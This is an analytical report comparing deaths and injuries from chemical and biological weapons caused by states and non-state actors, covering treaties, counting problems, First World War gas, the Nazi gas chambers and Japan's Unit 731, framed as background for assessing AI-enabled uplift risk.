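# Deaths and injuries from chemical and biological weapons: states compared with non-state actors, and what the record implies for AI-enabled catastrophe

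## What is being compared and how the harm is counted

Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them with a germ or expose them to a poison that a living thing produces. Armies, secret services, insurgents, cults and lone criminals have all used one or the other since German forces released chlorine at Ypres, Belgium, in 1915. This report compares how many of the deaths and injuries since then were caused by governments and how many by groups and individuals acting on their own, and examines why the totals differ.

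People who assess the dangers of advanced AI have to decide which attackers to worry about most, because a safeguard that stops an untrained person from getting help from a chatbot does little against a state with its own laboratories. Much of the concern so far centres on the untrained person. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a report commissioned by California's governor in which experts found growing evidence that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) add to the risk of novices using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists use the word uplift for the ability that a person or group gains from AI beyond what they could do without it. The harm uplift might cause depends partly on who wants these weapons, who manages to use them and how many people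 they hurt, and the historical record is one of the few guides to that.

### Weapons and attackers

The legal definition of a chemical weapon depends more on purpose than on chemistry. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its action on life processes. It becomes a weapon when someone makes, stores or uses it for a purpose that the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons does not permit. For example, the chlorine that cities use to clean drinking water becomes a weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. For counting harm, a chemical weapon can be defined more narrowly as a toxic chemical that someone uses to kill, injure or incapacitate people.

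Tear gas and herbicides are borderline cases of chemical weapons. Police may lawfully use tear gas, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon. The treaty does not define herbicides, but under the OPCW's guide a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone sprays it to harm people. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues, 2025), a review covering antiquity to 2023, includes the defoliants that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, though a stricter list would leave them out.

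A biological weapon is a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin from one, used to cause disease or death. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, separates biological agents, which reproduce, from toxins, which are poisons of biological origin and resemble chemical weapons. International law treats toxins as both chemical and biological, while casualty counts usually class them as biological. There are exceptions. Honeyman and colleagues list the 1978 killing of the Bulgarian exile Georgi Markov in London as a chemical attack, although the pellet that killed him contained ricin, a toxin from castor beans. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, classes toxins as biological when describing the databases of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. About half of the biological events in START's main database involve a toxin, so a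 reader who takes "biological" to mean germs will overestimate how often terrorists have tried to spread them.

A state actor is a government, its armed forces or its agencies, acting under official authority. A non-state actor is a group or individual not acting under any government's authority, including terrorists, cults, insurgents and criminals. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, defines the term in nearly the same way, as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This report omits "lawful" because a pilot who gasses a village on government orders breaks the law, but those deaths still count as caused by the state.

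Insurgent groups, which are armed groups that fight a government and often hold territory, are non-state actors even when they resemble a state. Binder complains that researchers have grouped them with terrorists for decades. The difference matters because an insurgent army often has more money and a more stable place to work than a terrorist cell.

An insider is a person who misuses lawful access to a laboratory, its materials or its training. This report counts an insider who attacks without orders as a non-state actor, even when a government paid for the laboratory, because it classifies attacks by who intended them. That choice is open to argument, since the state could fairly be said to have supplied the means. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a study of laboratory incidents, attributes the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States to this kind of access,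 because the attacker needed samples from a research laboratory and experience gained by doing research.

A mass-casualty event is one attack, campaign or release that kills or injures at least 50 people. The number is a working choice. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, uses almost the same one. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, including one in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Any such threshold produces odd results near the edge. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five, so they fall below it, as do most assassinations. The 1984 poisoning of salad bars in Oregon killed nobody but counts because it sickened hundreds. A global catastrophe is an event that kills about 100 million people or more, and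 no chemical or biological attack has come close to that.

### What the treaties forbid

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, in force since 8 February 1928, bans the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not ban making or keeping the weapons. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the parties bound themselves only towards one another. A government could therefore retaliate with gas after a gas attack, or use gas against a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group, without breaching the Protocol. Many governments ratified with reservations that stated these limits, though most have since withdrawn them. Japan did not ratify until after the Second World War, according to the editorial *Chemical and biological weapons*. By April 2025 the Protocol had 146 parties, and most governments and legal scholars now regard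 its ban as customary law that binds every state.

Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of anthrax. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The first article, as UNODA reproduces it, does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but a state that may not possess a weapon cannot lawfully use it either. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

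The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines both bans. Under Article I, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, each party agrees never "under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, and must destroy its existing stocks. The phrase "under any circumstances" closes a gap in the Protocol, because an enemy's violation no longer frees a government to retaliate in kind.

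All three are agreements between states and apply to individuals only through national law. The biological convention requires each party to prohibit these weapons on its own territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council extended this duty by ordering all states to pass and enforce laws against any non-state actor who tries to make or acquire them. The casualty count includes victims whether or not the attack was legal at the time. For example, it includes villagers gassed by a colonial army in the 1920s, even though the army may not have breached the Protocol.

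### Programmes, uses, accidents and experiments

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between having a weapons programme, using a weapon, releasing an agent by accident and experimenting on prisoners. A government can run a programme for years without using the weapon. Such a programme adds nothing to the toll of attacks, though it may reveal the government's intentions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) lists eleven states that had an offensive biological programme at some time between 1915 and 2000. At least one such programme was active in most years of the twentieth century, but the weapons were used less often.

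Use means releasing an agent in order to harm people. Gas barrages, gas chambers and the deliberate contamination of a salad bar all count. The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk does not, because it was an accident, though the state was responsible for the deaths. Experiments on prisoners are harder to classify. Scientists acting on a government's authority deliberately exposed their victims and often meant to kill them, but they were not attacking an enemy. German and Japanese researchers both tested pathogens on people during the Second World War. Japan also used germs against Chinese soldiers and civilians, so a total for Japan can easily combine deaths from experiments with deaths from attacks.

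A counting rule, as used here, is a stated choice of the period, agents, events and measure that determine a total. One such choice is whether to include accidents and experiments. Governments have run almost all large programmes, so including accidents and experiments raises the state total and barely changes the non-state total. Leaving them out gives a fairer picture of who attacks people with these weapons, but a poorer one of how much harm the weapons have done. Some published counts do not clearly separate attacks from other events. The 2017 study's tally of biological weapons use, for example, includes possible uses and outbreaks connected to biological warfare.

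### Why the figures are uncertain

Governments have hidden much of the evidence. Carus writes that much about biological warfare remains unknown because officials deliberately destroyed records, some surviving files are still secret, and academics have not yet studied parts of the subject. The destroyed records are the most lasting loss, since no later release of documents can replace them. Evidence about states is also more likely to be missing, because a state can burn an archive or classify it for decades, while a cult's members usually end up in court, where prosecutors present the evidence in public.

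Propaganda distorts the record the other way, by adding attacks that never happened. During the Korean War, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare on an enormous scale. Soviet documents that became public in 1998 showed the charge to be fraudulent, but according to the Wilson Center's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016), China and North Korea still maintained it 18 years later. Other false stories survive because historians repeat them. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) concludes that several supposed attacks never took place or rest on poor evidence. One example, discussed in *Biological Warfare in the 17th Century* (Carus, 2016), is the story that Russian troops catapulted plague corpses into Reval in 1710, when plague had in fact reached the city before the Russian army did.

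Natural epidemics make it hard to count the deaths from an attack, even when the attack certainly happened. *Biological Warfare* (Christopher et al., 1997), a paper from the US Army's infectious-disease institute, describes this problem in some of the earliest attempts at germ warfare. An army that spreads plague or cholera may well do so where the disease already circulates and war has wrecked the water supply and hospitals. A historian may later find a death count for the district, but nothing that separates the people the attack infected from those who would have fallen ill anyway. The estimate then depends on assumptions about how many people would have died without the attack and how far the infection spread from its source, and reasonable people can choose very different values for both.

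Explosives raise a similar problem for chemical attacks. A truck bomb that carries chlorine kills some people by blast and others by gas, and hospitals in a war zone seldom record which. Binder's death figures cover only people known to have died from the effects of the agent. Honeyman and colleagues give one figure for everyone killed in a series of chlorine attacks and truck bombings by Iraqi insurgents, so adding numbers from the two sources would mix different measures.

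The death toll also depends on how long survivors are followed. Mustard gas can scar the lungs and cause cancer long after exposure, so a count that stops at the end of a battle misses some of the deaths. Researchers who follow survivors for decades have to separate deaths caused by the gas from those caused by smoking, age and other factors.

The counts also depend on what becomes public. START's researchers use only public sources, and they suspect they found so many American cases because American courts are open, not because the United States has more attackers. Elsewhere the authorities may never name a suspect. All but two of the events that Chinese authorities reported between 1990 and 2024 date from 1998, when they attributed 22 to one group. Even a long trial did not establish how many people were injured when a criminal group released an irritant gas in Hawaiian nightclubs five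 times between 2015 and 2017. In START's main database, there is too little public information to count the deaths in 28 attacks and the injuries in 38, and Binder thinks the true figures are probably higher.

These errors affect the total unequally because harm from chemical and biological weapons is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for most of it. Omitting a nightclub attack barely changes the total, while a doubtful estimate for one wartime campaign can shift it by more than all the small attacks combined.

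### Where the figures come from

Historians' reviews cover the longest period and are the main source for wars. Their quality depends on which reports and events they include. Honeyman and colleagues screened 788 reports and kept 72, dropped events that the reports called unconfirmed, and read only work in English. They did not search journalism systematically. They resolved conflicting accounts by agreement among themselves, but still made a serious error. They attribute the opioid gas in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege to the Chechen hostage-takers, although Russian security forces pumped it into the building. As a result, more than a hundred deaths caused by a state are counted as caused by a non-state actor.

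Event databases list attacks one by one, which makes them easier to check. START says it built its own because most earlier ones gave every source equal weight and made little effort to confirm that an event had happened. Its main database begins in 1990 and covers non-state actors with an ideological motive, while a newer trial database covers ordinary criminals. Neither includes governments, so comparing states with non-state actors requires other sources. The online version, START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, lists its last update as 31 December 2024, so evidence on later attacks has to come from elsewhere.

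Official investigations usually give the best evidence on a single event, because investigators can collect samples and question witnesses. Since 1987, the UN Secretary-General has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal basis. OPCW inspectors have investigated attacks in Syria, and criminal courts have examined attacks by cults and lone poisoners. But investigators need access to the site of an attack, and in a war the suspected government may control it.

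## Poison gas from 1915 to 1945: battlefields, colonial wars and the Nazi gas chambers

The chlorine attack at Ypres on 22 April 1915 was the first successful large-scale use of gas in war, but both sides had already tried milder chemicals. French troops fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and in January 1915 the Germans shelled Russian positions at Bolimów, west of Warsaw, with a liquid irritant. Neither had much effect. At Ypres German soldiers released about 150 tonnes of chlorine, and the wind carried it over French, Algerian, British and Canadian troops who had no protection.

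*One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) traces the attack to an initiative by the chemist Fritz Haber. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had brought Haber into a commission on chemical weapons. Falkenhayn mainly wanted a diversion while he moved troops to the Eastern Front, and had no reserves ready to exploit the gap the gas opened.

According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a 2025 review, the attack clearly violated the Hague agreements. The signatories had promised in 1899 not to use projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gas, but after the war defenders of the attack argued that the promise did not cover gas released from fixed equipment.

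The other armies followed. French generals decided to use gas largely without consulting politicians, while the British cabinet agreed only after several meetings. British troops first released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and in three days their own gas killed seven of them and injured more than 2,600. Russia took over a year to respond with gas. Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States also used gas before the war ended. *Poison Gas*, published by Arming All Sides, puts the total used by all armies at 124,208 tons.

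### Counting the gassed of the First World War

Most accounts of gas casualties in the First World War give about 90,000 dead and 1.3 million injured. These figures are sums of national totals and go back to a table that Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical-warfare officer, published in 1937. Prentiss's 1.3 million included the dead, but some later writers give it as the number of injured alone. Barth, Worek and colleagues (2023), in *Trauma-toxicology*, give 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million nonfatal casualties, and Honeyman and colleagues also report 1.3 million injured. The Russian share, as Brooke (2013) reports it in the *Moscow Times*, also suggests a lower number of injured. If 419,340 injured Russians were 34 per cent of the total, the armies recorded about 1.23 million injuries.

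That error is small compared with the doubt about Russia. Brooke gives 56,000 Russian dead, or 63 per cent of all gas deaths in the war. On these figures, about 12 per cent of gassed Russians died, compared with roughly 4 per cent in the other armies. A higher death rate is believable because Russian soldiers received effective masks late and often did not use them properly. Vladimir Ipatieff, the chemist who ran Russia's chemical committee, recalled that the first big attack poisoned seven or eight thousand men in one night and killed most of them. But historians dispute the Russian numbers, and Arming All Sides treats the toll as unknown. Without the 56,000, the total falls to about 33,000.

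The western figures are uncertain too. Faith (2016), in the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Gas Warfare*, calls the casualty data "inherently inaccurate" and finds dependable numbers for only four countries.

| Country | Killed and wounded by gas |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 186,000 |
| France | 130,000 |
| Germany | 107,000 |
| United States | 73,000 |
| Total | 496,000 |

Faith took these numbers from a 1986 history by L. F. Haber, Fritz Haber's son. Prentiss had about 190,000 casualties for France and 200,000 for Germany, and his count differs from Haber's by more than 150,000 even without the Eastern Front. Several other estimates are close to the lower count. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) gives about half a million victims, and *Arming All Sides* gives half a million casualties on the Western Front, 25,000 of them fatal.

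Britain's record of its gas casualties is well kept but has gaps. The official figures are 180,983 soldiers gassed and 6,062 dead, which many people consider too low, according to *The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War*. Medical units counted the men who reached them, so a soldier who suffocated in a trench that the enemy then captured might appear only as missing. Other errors raised the count, and historians suspect that some American soldiers claimed to have been gassed in order to leave the front.

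Estimates for single attacks vary even more. A table by Nicholls for Scientists for Global Responsibility gives 350 deaths among 7,000 casualties for the first day at Ypres, while Doglia (2018) gives 5,000 dead and 14,000 wounded for the battle. Allied governments had a motive to circulate high numbers because they wanted to turn opinion in the neutral United States against Germany.

Gas probably killed between 30,000 and 90,000 soldiers and injured at least half a million. Even 90,000 deaths would be only about 1 per cent of the war's military dead.

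### Gas against opponents who could not reply

After 1918 governments mostly used gas against people who had no gas of their own. Spanish forces attacked the Riffians, the Berber rebels of northern Morocco, with gas shells and mustard bombs between 1921 and 1926. Honeyman and colleagues found no casualty figures for this campaign, for British use against the Red Army in 1919, for the Red Army's use against peasant rebels at Tambov in 1921, or for Soviet attacks in Xinjiang in the 1930s. Any total for states therefore counts the casualties of these campaigns as zero.

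Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using mustard gas on a large scale that December, with Mussolini's authorization. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, and Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol. The emperor, Haile Selassie, protested, and Red Cross doctors documented the injuries, but the League's members did not impose sanctions strong enough to stop the attacks. Honeyman and colleagues put the toll at 15,000. They call these "casualties" in their text, which normally includes the wounded, but list them all as deaths in their table. "Casualties" is the safer reading, and it leaves the number of dead unknown.

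Japan's gas war in China was longer and left more records. The Japanese army had secretly made poison gas since 1929 and used it within two weeks of the start of full-scale war in July 1937. The historian Walter Grunden, in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, counts up to 2,091 uses by 1945. Most involved tear gas or irritant smoke, which General Hata Shunroku, a former commander in China, told American interrogators his troops could use at any time. The Japanese also used lethal agents. During three days of fighting at Ichang in October 1941, gas caused 1,600 confirmed casualties, 600 of them fatal. In May 1942, Japanese troops gassed people hiding in tunnels at Beitan, a village in Hebei province, and killed more than 800, according to *Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1997).

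That article gives 80,000 Chinese casualties, including 10,000 deaths, and Honeyman and colleagues estimate at least 10,000 dead and 72,000 injured. Chinese army records from 1946 give much lower figures of 26,968 casualties and 2,086 deaths. Grunden's lowest estimate, 36,968, is exactly 10,000 higher than the army's casualty figure, which suggests a miscopied digit. The army's figures are probably too low. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* explains that they cover almost only regular troops and leave out operations against guerrillas, in which many villagers died. The deaths at Beitan alone would equal more than a third of the deaths in the army's records.

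Two decisions after the war made it harder to produce a better count. Japanese officials burned documents when Japan surrendered. American prosecutors collected medical records and eyewitness accounts for the Tokyo war crimes trial, but they dropped the gas charge after the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service intervened, and no court ever tested the evidence.

### Why the main armies held back in the Second World War

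Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had gas when they entered the Second World War or soon acquired it. Many people expected them to use it, but they did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The usual explanation is that fear of retaliation in kind deterred them, though Honeyman and colleagues call this only a possible reason.

The best evidence that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas comes from Japan, because its army fought one enemy that could retaliate and another that could not. It used gas some 2,000 times, mainly in China, but only a few times against Allied forces in the Pacific. In the summer of 1944 it withdrew gas munitions from its field units so that no desperate commander could provoke American retaliation. General Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, told interrogators in 1946 that American industrial strength had made gas too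 dangerous for Japan to use, and that President Roosevelt's warning of retaliation had strengthened this view.

Tojo's statement may be unreliable, because he was about to stand trial and lied about other matters, including the use of lethal gas in China. Terrain also mattered, because Japanese troops in the Pacific were mostly defending small islands, where gas could easily have harmed them too. In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan went on gassing the Chinese, yet Japan used more lethal and blistering agents in China over the following year. The United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific at the time to carry out the threat. The record therefore supports the view that deterrence worked between armies that could hurt each other, but it gives little sign that one country's threat protected another.

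American restraint had several causes, including deterrence. In late 1943, after heavy losses at Tarawa, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japanese island defences. His superiors refused, partly because they feared giving Hitler a pretext to use it against an Allied landing in France. After Germany's defeat, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan, but was refused on "moral and policy grounds". Roosevelt had detested gas, and American supplies in the Pacific were short for most of the war. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, argues that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy and that the alliance's needs shaped it throughout.

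Germany refrained from gas warfare partly because its leaders overestimated their enemies. Hitler's advisers were sure that Britain and the United States had weapons similar to Germany's nerve agents and that a gas war would go badly for Germany. In fact, the western Allies had no nerve agents.

### The gas chambers

While the German army did not use its gas on the battlefield, other parts of the German state used gas to kill prisoners and patients. In 1940 and 1941 officials used carbon monoxide to kill about 70,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses. The SS and police then used gas in the genocide of the Jews and to kill Roma, Soviet prisoners of war and others. The figures below are rounded from the estimates that Holocaust museums and historians generally accept.

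| Camp | Gas | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treblinka | Engine exhaust | About 900,000 |
| Belzec | Engine exhaust | About 435,000 |
| Sobibor | Engine exhaust | At least 170,000 |
| Chelmno | Engine exhaust | At least 150,000 |
| Auschwitz-Birkenau | Hydrogen cyanide | About 1.1 million from all causes, of whom roughly 900,000 died by gas |

The camps that used engine exhaust killed about 1.65 million people, nearly twice as many as hydrogen cyanide killed at Auschwitz. Guards shot some of these victims, so the number killed by gas is a little lower. Majdanek used both hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide, but most of the roughly 80,000 people who died there were not gassed.

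The evidence on deaths in the Nazi gas chambers is better than for most of the battlefields. In January 1943 British codebreakers intercepted a German message reporting that 1,274,166 people had been brought to Belzec, Sobibor, Treblinka and Majdanek by the end of 1942, including 434,508 to Belzec. For Auschwitz, historians compare deportation records with the camp's register, because the SS did not register the people it gassed on arrival.

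Honeyman and colleagues record the gas chambers as a single event with 1.6 million deaths and do not separate the two gases. They name only three camps, Sachsenhausen, Mauthausen and Auschwitz. The number is too high for those three and too low for all the camps together, so it should not be used as a count for either.

### Whether genocide by gas belongs in the total

Gas killed about 2.5 million people in the Nazi camps, compared with perhaps 115,000 in all the battlefield and colonial campaigns for which Honeyman and colleagues have a figure. Including the camps therefore makes the total for these thirty years more than twenty times larger, and states caused all of the additional deaths.

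The case for counting the gas chamber deaths is that a government deliberately used toxic chemicals to kill people. The treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, so it does not matter that hydrogen cyanide reached Auschwitz as a commercial pesticide. The victims' helplessness is a poor reason to leave them out, because historians count the villagers in the tunnels at Beitan, who could not escape either. A record of states' use of poison would also mislead most readers if it omitted the largest case.

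One argument against counting the gas chambers as a use of chemical weapons is that a weapon is ordinarily used to attack an enemy, and the SS already had complete control over its victims. The SS also did not depend on gas to kill them. German forces and their helpers shot about two million Jews and starved many others, so most of those who died in the gas chambers would probably have died by other means. But that reasoning would also exclude some of the soldiers who died of gas in 1917, since artillery would have killed them anyway.

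A broad rule would also cover cases that few people would think of as chemical warfare, such as American states' executions of prisoners with hydrogen cyanide. Honeyman and colleagues use a broad rule and include the 913 members of the Peoples Temple cult who died by cyanide at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, which adds to the non-state death toll.

Whether to count the gas chambers depends partly on the question. Treblinka is little help in estimating how likely a government is to attack another country with gas, because the killers there faced no defence and no threat of retaliation. But it cannot reasonably be left out of an estimate of how much harm governments have done with toxic chemicals. Counting only hydrogen cyanide, because armies had used it as a weapon and had not used engine exhaust, would include the people gassed at Auschwitz and exclude those gassed at Treblinka, although the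 same government killed both for the same reason.

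## Unit 731 and Japan's germ warfare in China

While the Japanese army was gassing Chinese troops and villagers, some of its doctors were developing germ weapons. From 1933 they infected prisoners in Manchuria with plague, cholera and other diseases, and from 1939 they released germs against Soviet and Chinese soldiers and over Chinese towns. Historians agree on most of what the doctors did, but published estimates of the deaths range from a few thousand to more than half a million.

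### Ishii's network

The programme began with Ishii Shiro, an army surgeon with a doctorate in microbiology who had spent two years visiting laboratories in Europe and North America. *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* (Johnson, 2021) describes him as captivated by germs as a cheap weapon of the future. In 1932 the army's leaders approved his plan for an epidemic-prevention laboratory at the Army Medical School in Tokyo. According to the historian Tsuneishi, in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), the laboratory's real purpose was to develop biological weapons. In a final lecture, printed as *731 部隊？なぜ今？* (2024), Tsuneishi explained that the school was under pressure to shrink because civilian universities already trained doctors, and that weapons research gave it a reason to survive.

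Experiments on prisoners began in the autumn of 1933 at Beiyinhe, a village south of Harbin in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. About ten doctors worked there under false names. Other officers knew of the experiments, including Endo Saburo, a staff officer who helped Ishii set up the site. Endo also inspected a second site, where army scientists were testing poisons and electric shocks on prisoners. He wrote in his diary on 16 November 1933 that he could not sleep that night. Tsuneishi takes the diary as evidence that the army as a whole, not just Ishii, organised the experiments.

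In 1936, with the emperor's approval, the secret group became a permanent part of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria. It was commonly called Unit 731, but its official title was the Epidemic Prevention Department, to which the army later added "Water Supply". The title was a cover, though the unit did fight epidemics and purify water for troops. The water-supply role brought in army medics, who raised its strength from several hundred to about 1,500, and by 1945 it had around 3,000 members. Its headquarters at Pingfang, outside Harbin, was ready for research by the autumn of 1939. The Japanese told local people that the complex was a lumber mill, and the staff called the prisoners logs.

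Sister units opened in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou, and in Singapore in 1942. At the end of 1939 the network had 10,045 staff, of whom 4,898 worked in Tokyo and Pingfang. Many of the rest probably did ordinary medical work, so the total is higher than the number of people developing weapons. Civilian scientists also took part. Eight junior academics from Kyoto Imperial University joined Unit 731 in the spring of 1938, and professors in Tokyo and Kyoto did contract research in their own laboratories.

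The occupation gave the doctors a steady supply of prisoners. Most were Chinese, including captured guerrillas, criminals and people the Japanese had seized on the streets of Harbin, and some were Soviet prisoners or Russian exiles. Historians know of no prisoner who survived, so the evidence comes from the perpetrators and the few records left after the war.

### Deaths in the experiments

The best-documented count of deaths in the experiments is 850. Tsuneishi compiled it from a 1947 report by two American investigators, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, and from a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist took to Japan in July 1943. Tsuneishi counts each specimen as one person who died in an experiment. Plague accounts for 180 of the deaths, cholera for 135, epidemic haemorrhagic fever for 101 and tuberculosis for 82.

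The count of 850 includes 66 specimens from a plague epidemic in Changchun, then the capital of Japan's puppet state in Manchuria. Matsumura's *「シンキョウ・ノウアン ペスト リュウコウ」 (1940ネン) ト 731ブタイ (ジョウ)* shows that Unit 731 went there in 1940 to fight the disease and gathered data from the sick and the dead. Those 66 people may have caught plague in the city rather than in a laboratory, and without them the count falls to 784. But the list stops two years before the war ended and leaves out people who died in open-air bomb tests.

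Most specialists accept a figure of about 3,000 deaths at Pingfang by 1945. It fits testimony from the 1949 Soviet trial of captured Japanese personnel at Khabarovsk, where witnesses said the unit killed 500 to 600 prisoners a year. At that rate, 3,000 people would have died in the five or six years when the site was fully working. The figure therefore depends on the perpetrators' recollections and not on a register of names.

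Higher estimates cover more places. The American historian Sheldon Harris put the number of prisoners killed at Pingfang and similar sites at 12,000 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, 'Factories of Death' in WWII*. The writer Daniel Barenblatt gives at least 20,000 in an opinion article, *Horrors of Japanese Unit 731's biowarfare cruelty persist* (2025), and includes people killed in army field hospitals. Nobody has a list that would confirm either number, but the wider scope is justified because Japanese archives released in 2025 confirmed that other units also experimented on people (Pons, *In Japan, newly released archives reveal the scale of human experimentation*, 2025). The toll for the whole network was therefore probably well above Pingfang's 3,000, but nobody knows by how much.

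### Plague in Ningbo

Ishii's men first used germs in battle in August 1939, near the end of a border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan. They put bacteria that cause intestinal disease into a river where Soviet troops drew water. Few Soviet soldiers seem to have fallen ill. Tsuneishi thinks Ishii's group knew the attack was unlikely to work and wanted a trial under combat conditions. At least one Japanese soldier caught typhoid from a drum of the contaminated water and died.

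In 1940 the unit began attacking Chinese cities from the air, using its sister unit in Nanjing as a base. On 27 October Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas, along with grain and cotton, on the centre of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. The first victim died on 30 October. Doctors identified plague within days, and officials sealed off the district, which was later burned. The last two victims died on 2 December. Two Ningbo researchers later traced the dead and published a list of 106 names in 1994.

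Several other counts come close to that list. A local newspaper had reported 93 deaths by 28 November, an inquiry by the Chinese health authorities found 97, and a Chinese medical article gave 99. The attackers also made an estimate. Kaneko Junichi, an army doctor in Ishii's network, included a table of past attacks in a December 1943 paper on calculating the effect of plague fleas. The paper formed part of the doctoral thesis that Kaneko submitted to the University of Tokyo after the war. The thesis was never published, but the researcher Nasu Shigeo found it in Japan's National Diet Library.

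The historian Zhou Donghua (2020), in *1940 年宁波鼠疫"敌机散毒"考*, reports that Kaneko's entry for Ningbo gives 104 deaths among people infected directly by the attack and another 1,450 among people who caught the disease later. The first number is only two short of the list of names, so Kaneko probably had good information. The second was calculated. Local records show far fewer further deaths, and the outbreak was over in about five weeks. A death toll obtained by adding up Kaneko's table therefore mixes an approximate count with the output of a formula.

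The thesis is much better evidence that the attacks happened. Matsumura's *731 ブタイ ニ ヨル サイキンセン ト センジ・センゴ イガク* (2013) uses it and a thesis by Takahashi Masahiko, who ran Unit 731's plague section, to conclude that the Japanese scattered plague fleas in more than ten places in China between 1940 and 1942 and killed many people.

Some have doubted that the attack caused the Ningbo plague. Zhou was answering a Chinese historian who had called the plague attacks a construction of wartime and postwar nationalism. During the war, Robert Pollitzer, a League of Nations plague expert, questioned whether aircraft could spread the disease in the way local officials described. Rong Qirong, who led a government inquiry in January 1941, found the evidence insufficient because nobody had tested the material dropped on Ningbo and doctors had kept poor records of the first cases. Plague was also present that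 year in neighbouring Fujian province, so a natural outbreak was possible.

Both men changed their minds about the air attacks after a later one on Changde, and later evidence supports their revised view. Ningbo newspapers reported an aircraft over the city on the morning of 27 October, and Kaneko's table gives the same date. The diary of Imoto Kumao, a Japanese staff officer, shows that planners had chosen Ningbo as a target by 18 September. Zhou also suspects an earlier release on 5 October, when two newspapers described aircraft trailing white smoke, but no outbreak followed.

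The documents also show that the attacks were operations of the Japanese state, with orders from the top of its army. Imoto discussed the attacks with Ishii's officers, and on 25 November 1940 the chief of the army general staff, Sugiyama Hajime, ordered that year's trials to finish by the end of the month and demanded strict secrecy.

### Jinhua and Changde

Other air attacks killed fewer people, as far as the records show. A plague outbreak in Quzhou, inland from Ningbo, lasted 24 days in 1940 and killed 21. On 28 November aircraft dropped small granules over Jinhua, in the same province. Hospital staff collected some and reported plague bacteria, but no epidemic followed, according to Rong's wartime report. Zhou quotes that report but counts Jinhua among the places where plague broke out.

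In November 1941, Japanese aircraft dropped infected material on Changde, a city in Hunan province. According to Tsuneishi, the Chinese had learned from the previous year's attacks and kept casualties in single digits, but the Japanese colonel who led the mission reported a severe epidemic. Barenblatt puts the deaths at more than 10,400. The two figures probably measure different things. Tsuneishi's looks like a count of cases identified soon after the attack, while Barenblatt's covers the surrounding area. The higher figure would require plague to have spread through the countryside for a long time with little official notice. That is possible in a poor region at war, but Barenblatt's article does not explain how anyone counted the dead.

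### The losses in Zhejiang

The largest operation took place in 1942 and went badly wrong for Japan. The army invaded Zhejiang and neighbouring Jiangxi to destroy airfields where American bombers could land after raiding Japan. Ishii's men were to contaminate the ground so that Chinese troops could not follow when the Japanese withdrew. They mainly used cholera, and also gave Chinese prisoners contaminated food before releasing them.

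Japanese soldiers then entered the contaminated area. More than 10,000 fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. In his lecture, Tsuneishi blames poor communication, because the germs were apparently spread before the Japanese troops had left. The disaster also embarrassed Ishii because he had promoted a water filter of his own design as the army's protection against such diseases, and it had not protected these men.

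The figure of 1,700 comes from a Japanese medic whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He told interrogators that he had seen the statistics at the Nanjing unit's headquarters and believed the real number was much higher, because officers routinely reduced unpleasant figures. The figure depends on his memory, as nobody has produced the document. Some of the soldiers may also have caught cholera that was already in the area. Still, historians generally accept his account, and he had little reason to invent a disaster for his own side.

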